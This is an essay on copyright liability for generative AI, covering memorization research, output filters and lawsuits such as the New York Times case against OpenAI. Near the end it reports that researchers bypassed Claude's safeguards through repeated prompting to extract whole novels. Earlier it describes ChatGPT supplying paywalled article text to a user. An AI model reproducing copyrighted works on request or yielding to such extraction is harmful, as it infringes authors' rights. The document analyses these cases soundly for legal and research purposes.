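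Developers can align a model before or after deployment, and a developer who dislikes the results can go back and change the data. Lee and her coauthors conclude that no single link in the chain contains the copyright problem. Whether an image generator draws Snoopy or an ordinary beagle depends on the data, the training, the fine-tuning, the deployed system and the prompt, and a different company may control each of them. In the bridge example, the curator could have made copying much less likely by removing the reposts, but the newspaper will probably complain to the chatbot company, because it sees its words in the chatbot's output.

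This also makes it easier for everyone to blame someone else. The curator can say she never trained a model, and the chatbot company can say it never chose the data. But under the law, several of them may be liable for different acts.

### Why fair use doesn't settle the matter

US courts weigh four factors in deciding fair use: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. A chatbot that explains the collapse in its own words may not need the defence, because copyright doesn't protect facts. One that reproduces the whole investigation copies all of the work without changing it and competes with the newspaper.

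Before generative AI, developers could make the simpler argument that copying works to build a system is fair if the system's final use doesn't compete with the works' authors. A plagiarism detector, for example, copies millions of essays, but nobody uses it to read them. Lee and colleagues accept this reasoning for systems that don't generate expression. They warn that fair use is "not a silver bullet" for those that do, because some of their outputs may infringe, which reopens the question of fair use at every earlier stage.

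This is a fuller answer to Gass than Lee could give on the panel. His precedents may still protect much of the training, but they don't give developers general immunity. The authors think a court could find that a model is fair use but that some of its outputs are not. A model may transform its training data far more than a copied output does, which favours the developer, but it may also contain much more of a work than appears in any one output.

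They also differ from Bracha in treating the copies in a training dataset as infringing unless a defence applies, so the developer has to justify those copies even if nobody reads them.

### Four rules that courts might adopt

Lee and colleagues describe four possible outcomes. The simplest is no liability for models, services or users. Developers would then have a reason to add generative components to other products just to launder copyrighted works through them. For example, a company could republish the bridge investigation by passing it through a chatbot. Lee and colleagues are surely right that courts are unlikely to accept this outcome, since it would leave little of copyright.

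Courts could instead impose liability for generations only. They would treat AI systems as creative tools like Photoshop, and users would have to check that what they published was lawful. This would favour developers and encourage them to offer indemnities, which are promises to cover customers' legal costs. It would be hard on the reader who asked an innocent question and couldn't have recognized the reporter's paragraphs. Courts would also need an exception for services built to infringe.

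Under notice and removal, a service would generally be lawful but would have to act on complaints. The notice-and-takedown procedure for websites mostly doesn't cover generative AI, because developers choose their own training data, but the authors expect courts to gradually move towards it out of habit. Copyright owners might submit whole catalogues for blocking, as they do with YouTube.

A complaint to a chatbot company is technically hard to act on because it concerns answers the chatbot hasn't given yet, and each might resemble the article in a different way. To stop an image generator from drawing Elsa from *Frozen*, a developer might have to steer it away from all cartoon characters with blond hair and blue dresses. In the newspaper's case, a filter would have to block the reporter's sentences without blocking the facts about the bridge.

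This rule could also change who publishes weights. If courts excused developers who can't remove a work from a released model, open models could continue. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to keep models trained on unlicensed works behind closed services with safeguards, an approach the authors associate with OpenAI, where Lee now works. Open models would then have to rely on public-domain and openly licensed material, or on very cautious training.

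Finally, courts could hold that the models themselves infringe. Developers would then need licences for their training data, and the authors call this an existential threat to many of them. Such a ruling would give the newspaper the most bargaining power. It would also favour companies that can afford to negotiate with thousands of publishers, though the authors don't dwell on this.

Notice and removal looks like the most natural compromise for a hosted chatbot, because it puts the duty on a company that can still change the system. But it works only as well as the company can recognize a copy.

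### What developers can change

In Boulder, Lee named several technical choices that could reduce copying. She likes retrieval because it makes it easier for the developer to trace an answer that resembles a document the system fetched. But a system that fetches an article can also repeat it word for word, so retrieval helps more with attribution than with preventing infringement.

A developer can also use an output filter to check a generation and, if necessary, block it before the user sees it. Lee first called exact copies a "really easy case" for a filter, then took it back, because someone still has to decide how much text must match before the filter blocks it. A short limit blocks common phrases, and a long one lets several copied sentences through. In a separate study with Daphne Ippolito, Florian Tramèr and others, she found that blocking exact copies gives false assurance, because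 a model can still produce close variants. Lee and colleagues suggest matching by resemblance, as social networks do to catch banned images, but they expect this to solve only part of the problem.

The remaining choice is which data to train on. A developer can leave out unlicensed works, though this can make the model worse. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sewon Min and others trained a language model only on public-domain and permissively licensed text. The model did worse on subjects that such text covers poorly. Even a licensed dataset may contain an article that somebody uploaded without permission.

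GenLaw's explainer on training data lists more of these choices. Dataset makers decide which websites to include, how to balance languages and what counts as "good" or "toxic" text. They can't inspect every example or afford a separate experiment for each decision, so they make many decisions without much testing. This weakens both the claim that a developer selected the data carefully enough to avoid infringement and the claim that the developer must have known a particular article was there.

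Disclosure could help outsiders judge. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Its preamble describes a broad overview, such as a list of the main data collections, rather than a technical account. The newspaper might find a web crawl or even its own site listed there, but it wouldn't learn how many reposts of the bridge investigation the developer kept, how the filters worked, or much about the other choices that GenLaw describes.

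Lee told the panel that there is "no easy, simple technical solution", though she was optimistic that technical methods could improve matters. That seems right, because removing repeats from the training data, filtering outputs and training the model to refuse would each prevent some copying that the others miss, but none can determine whether a partly similar output infringes copyright.

### Is "it depends" an answer?

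Lee and colleagues aim to identify the decisions that courts will have to make and the likely consequences of each. They say at the outset that they won't give definitive answers about who should be liable, so a judge might complain that their eight stages and four possible outcomes don't add up to a rule.

This is a reasonable division of labour for a judge, who has a particular defendant in court and can find out who chose the data, who ran the service and what the user typed. A ruling on "generative AI" as a whole would treat a chatbot that fetches news like a model trained on licensed photographs. The article also firmly concludes that dataset makers and model trainers can't escape direct liability by pleading that they didn't know a work was protected, and that the existing protections for web hosts mostly won't cover them.

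The complaint is stronger from people who must act before a trial, such as the newspaper deciding whether to sue or a small developer deciding whether to publish its weights. The authors concede they can't offer much certainty about the partly similar outputs that Lee raised in Boulder. Close questions of substantial similarity usually go to juries, which don't have to give reasons, so the next newspaper may learn very little even from a decided case.

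## What happened when memorization reached the courts

When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached Exhibit J, which showed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, could reproduce parts of 100 Times articles. The Times had given GPT-4 the first part of each article and let it write the rest. The exhibit puts each output beside the published article, with the matching words in red. Some of the red passages are hundreds of words long.

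Less than two weeks later, OpenAI answered on its blog that regurgitation was "a rare bug". The News Plaintiffs (2026), five news organizations including the Times, now quote that phrase against the company. OpenAI also said that the articles were years old and had spread to many other websites, and that the Times had manipulated its prompts. In court it added that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts. The Times replied that it had only typed in the first few words or sentences of its own articles. OpenAI still maintains, in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, that this is "not how people use ChatGPT".

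### What the exhibit proves about GPT-4

Lee distinguishes what a model has memorized from what its users see, and under that distinction both sides can be partly right. Her work doesn't show which side she thinks should win, and she now works for the defendant.

Exhibit J uses much the same method as the 2022 study she wrote with Carlini. When GPT-4 reproduces hundreds of words of an article exactly, luck and a good command of English can't explain the match, so the model must have encoded the article in its weights. OpenAI's complaint about the prompts doesn't affect this conclusion, because giving the model an article's first three paragraphs doesn't give it the fourth.

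The exhibit is weaker evidence of where OpenAI got the text, since a model could have memorized an article from reposts on other sites. As separate evidence on that point, the publishers say OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

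The exhibit proves very little about ordinary use. The Times itself picked the examples from its archive, about 6 million articles of which are now part of its lawsuit, and someone who can paste in the opening of an article usually has the rest. It would help to know how often the same prompts failed. In March 2026, OpenAI was still asking the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

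One exchange in the complaint looks more like ordinary use. A user tells ChatGPT that a paywall is blocking "Snow Fall", a Times feature about an avalanche, and asks for the first paragraph. ChatGPT supplies it, and then the next one. The user provided only the title, so OpenAI's objection to long excerpts in prompts doesn't apply, though one exchange doesn't show how often this happens.

### How rare is the "rare bug"?

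OpenAI reports in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that repeated the publishers' articles word for word, or 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words long, and researchers in Lee's field usually don't count a match shorter than about 37 words.

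A further 88 million conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter against regurgitation. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in March to hand them over. According to PPC Land, the experts on both sides found a total of 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations, which appear to include the older logs. If the experts searched the older logs as thoroughly as the rest, the filter isn't the main reason the number is so low.

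The available evidence suggests that ChatGPT rarely repeats news articles verbatim to its users. But each of these rates is a share of all conversations, including those about recipes and homework. A publisher would want to know how often users who ask for an article get one, and OpenAI says only that it trains its models to refuse. Even at a rate of 24 in 20 million, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim copies. A search for exact matches also misses the near-copies that Lee raised in Boulder.

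The News Plaintiffs reject the sample altogether. In a motion for sanctions filed in July, they allege that OpenAI deleted or replaced a tenth of the conversations chosen for the sample, and destroyed billions of others or compressed them until nobody could search them. The missing tenth alone can't save their case, because even if those conversations contained regurgitated articles ten times as often as the rest, the overall rate would only about double. The other deletions could matter more, because people who try to get around a paywall may be more likely than others to delete the chat.

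The publishers go too far in asking the court to declare that the logs show "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. Courts can make such a finding as a penalty for destroying evidence, but it would not be based on a measurement, and the counts by the publishers' own experts are evidence against it.

OpenAI claims more than its experiments show. Its expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. In another experiment, he used hostile prompts on 19 articles and recovered 2.3% of their text on average. But memorization is concentrated in a small number of works, so a small random sample can easily miss it. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts needed over 250 million prompts and special configurations to get partial copies of less than 2.6% of the articles. If the share of articles that can be partly extracted is close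 to 2.6%, a random sample of 19 has about a 60% chance of including none of them.

The brief treats 2.6% as negligible, but that would be about 157,000 of the Times's 6 million articles. The experts recovered, on average, less than 4.4% of each of these articles. OpenAI points out that the authors lost the Google Books case even though their researchers had recovered 16% of a book from search snippets. That comparison is fair up to a point, but an average of 4.4% could mean a sentence or two from every article or the whole of a few, and Exhibit J suggests that the amount varies widely.

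### What Judge Stein has decided so far

Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the case in Manhattan, let its main claims go ahead in April 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), he held that the examples of copied outputs, together with publicity about others, made it plausible that ChatGPT's users were infringing. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so he did not rule on how often infringement happens. He has since dismissed some of the other claims.

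OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked the judge in September 2026 to decide the central questions without a trial. OpenAI argues that training is fair use because it extracts facts and patterns of language, and that the rare copied passage doesn't change that. The publishers answer that the articles serve the same purpose in ChatGPT as in a newspaper, delivering news to readers. They add that OpenAI's own experts admit the models didn't need news articles to generalize, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The United States (2026) has filed in support of OpenAI, warning that a mistaken ruling would hold back scientific and creative progress.

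Regurgitation plays a smaller part in these motions than in the publicity about the case. PPC Land notes that the publishers are seeking judgment on copied outputs only against Microsoft for now, because they want a ruling on sanctions before they press that claim against OpenAI. OpenAI says in a footnote that any particular output would need its own infringement analysis. Stein could therefore decide whether training is fair use without deciding whether any ChatGPT answer infringed.

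He hadn't ruled on fair use by 11 November, and appears not to have done so by early December. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported on 11 November that the judge had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. One of them, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), directly addresses Exhibit J's weakness, arguing that courts should judge whether training is transformative by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". Sag formally supports neither party, but under that test OpenAI's chat logs would count for much more than the Times's prompts.

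### A memorization study in a dispute over code

In *Doe v. GitHub*, a court had already decided what a memorization study proves. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They claimed that Copilot reproduced their published code without their names and licence terms. US law forbids removing such information to assist infringement. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed those claims in 2024 because the programmers hadn't shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work.

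The plaintiffs had relied on what Tigar called the Carlini study, apparently *Quantifying Memorization*, which Lee co-wrote. Tigar was unpersuaded because the study wasn't exclusively about Copilot or the model behind it and didn't test the plaintiffs' code. He also noted that, according to the study, Copilot rarely produces memorized code in harmless situations, and mostly does so when prompted with a long excerpt that closely resembles the training data.

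Tigar was right that a general study can't show that a particular person's code came out of a particular product, so the programmers needed an example of their own. His use of the remark about long excerpts is less convincing. Newspaper readers seldom paste three paragraphs into a chatbot, but Copilot routinely uses the code around the cursor as its prompt, so someone editing a copy of a public project may supply a long matching excerpt without meaning to.

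Tigar let the programmers appeal the question of whether the law requires identical copies. The case was still before the Ninth Circuit at the end of August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026). If the appeal court rules that near-copies are enough, tests for approximate memorization will become much more useful to plaintiffs.

### Does the model contain a copy?

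Within a week in November 2025, two European courts reached opposite answers on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In Munich, the German music-rights organization GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT produced when users simply asked for them. The court found the lyrics too long and distinctive for coincidence and held that the models contained reproductions of them. German law lets developers copy works to analyse them, but the court held that this doesn't cover a lasting copy in the weights. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users, because their requests had been so simple. The judgment was still open to appeal.

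In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claims about outputs and about training, which had taken place outside the UK. Its remaining argument was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion wasn't one, because its weights didn't store the photographs and never had. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

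The two judgments conflict less than the headlines suggested. GEMA proved that the model reproduced its lyrics. Getty argued that it was enough for the training to have involved copying, and didn't try to prove that Stable Diffusion had memorized particular photographs. The London court would have a different case before it if a photographer could extract her picture from the weights, and a songwriter whose lyrics the model never reproduced would have trouble in Munich.

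James Grimmelmann and A. Feder Cooper make the fullest argument for the Munich view in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025). Both often write with Lee, who isn't an author of this paper. They start from the US Copyright Act, which defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with the help of a machine if necessary. A file of weights on a disk is such an object. If a model produces a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of a work, and that part wasn't in the prompt, the text must have come from the weights. The copying therefore took place in training, and the user's prompt, however devious, only revealed it.

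Cooper and Grimmelmann limit this to works that the model has memorized, and leave open whether such a copy infringes, since fair use might excuse it. The US Copyright Office took a similar position in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on AI training. It found a strong argument that copying a model's weights can itself infringe where the model has memorized protected expression. It also said that filters and other safeguards against copied outputs should help a developer's fair use defence, so both sides in the Times case can find support in the report.

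The best reply to Cooper and Grimmelmann is that their definition needs a lower limit on probability, which the statute doesn't supply. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts anybody could "reproduce" any book from any model. If Llama 3.1 70B has memorized a passage but would need billions of years to produce it, only somebody who already knew the passage could pick it out from the other outputs, and nobody could read the book this way. Calling the weights a copy of the book in that case stretches the word a long way.

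The reply works for passages like that one, but not for a song the model produces on request or an article it continues for hundreds of words after the opening sentence, because there the model supplies almost all of the information. Courts will have to choose a threshold probability somewhere between these cases, and the measurements can't settle where it should be. Once courts have chosen one, they can use the measurements to determine which passages fall above or below it.

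### What the whole-book extractions change

The two US rulings that OpenAI relies on most involved little regurgitation. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Claude had memorized the authors' books. But the authors didn't claim that any infringing output had reached a user, and Anthropic used software to block such outputs. Alsup held that the training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, and said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.

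Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that even prompts designed to extract text had produced no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book from Meta's Llama models. He too ruled for the developer, but reluctantly. According to Contreras (2026), his view was that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because the plaintiffs' lawyers had argued the case poorly. Sag accurately cites both rulings as holding that training is highly transformative, but neither judge had to consider a model that reproduces a plaintiff's book for its users.

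The whole novels that *Extracting books from production language models* recovered from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make Alsup's assumption easy to prove for some books. They also refute any claim that commercial chatbots keep only facts and patterns. They are much weaker evidence that regurgitation is common, because the researchers deliberately bypassed Claude's safeguards and had to prompt it repeatedly. The results are also more favorable to OpenAI than to its competitors, since the researchers recovered only about 4% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

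In the Times case, the extractions therefore help the publishers more on whether the model is a copy than on whether ordinary readers use ChatGPT instead of buying a newspaper. They also don't show that GPT-4 memorized any particular article, and memorization varies greatly from work to work. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, a study by Cooper and others that Sag cites in a later version, measured this in Llama 3.1 70B by looking for 50-token passages that the model would complete correctly at least half the time. These passages covered 42% of the first Harry Potter book but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, so J. K. Rowling would have had a far stronger case on memorization than Kadrey did.
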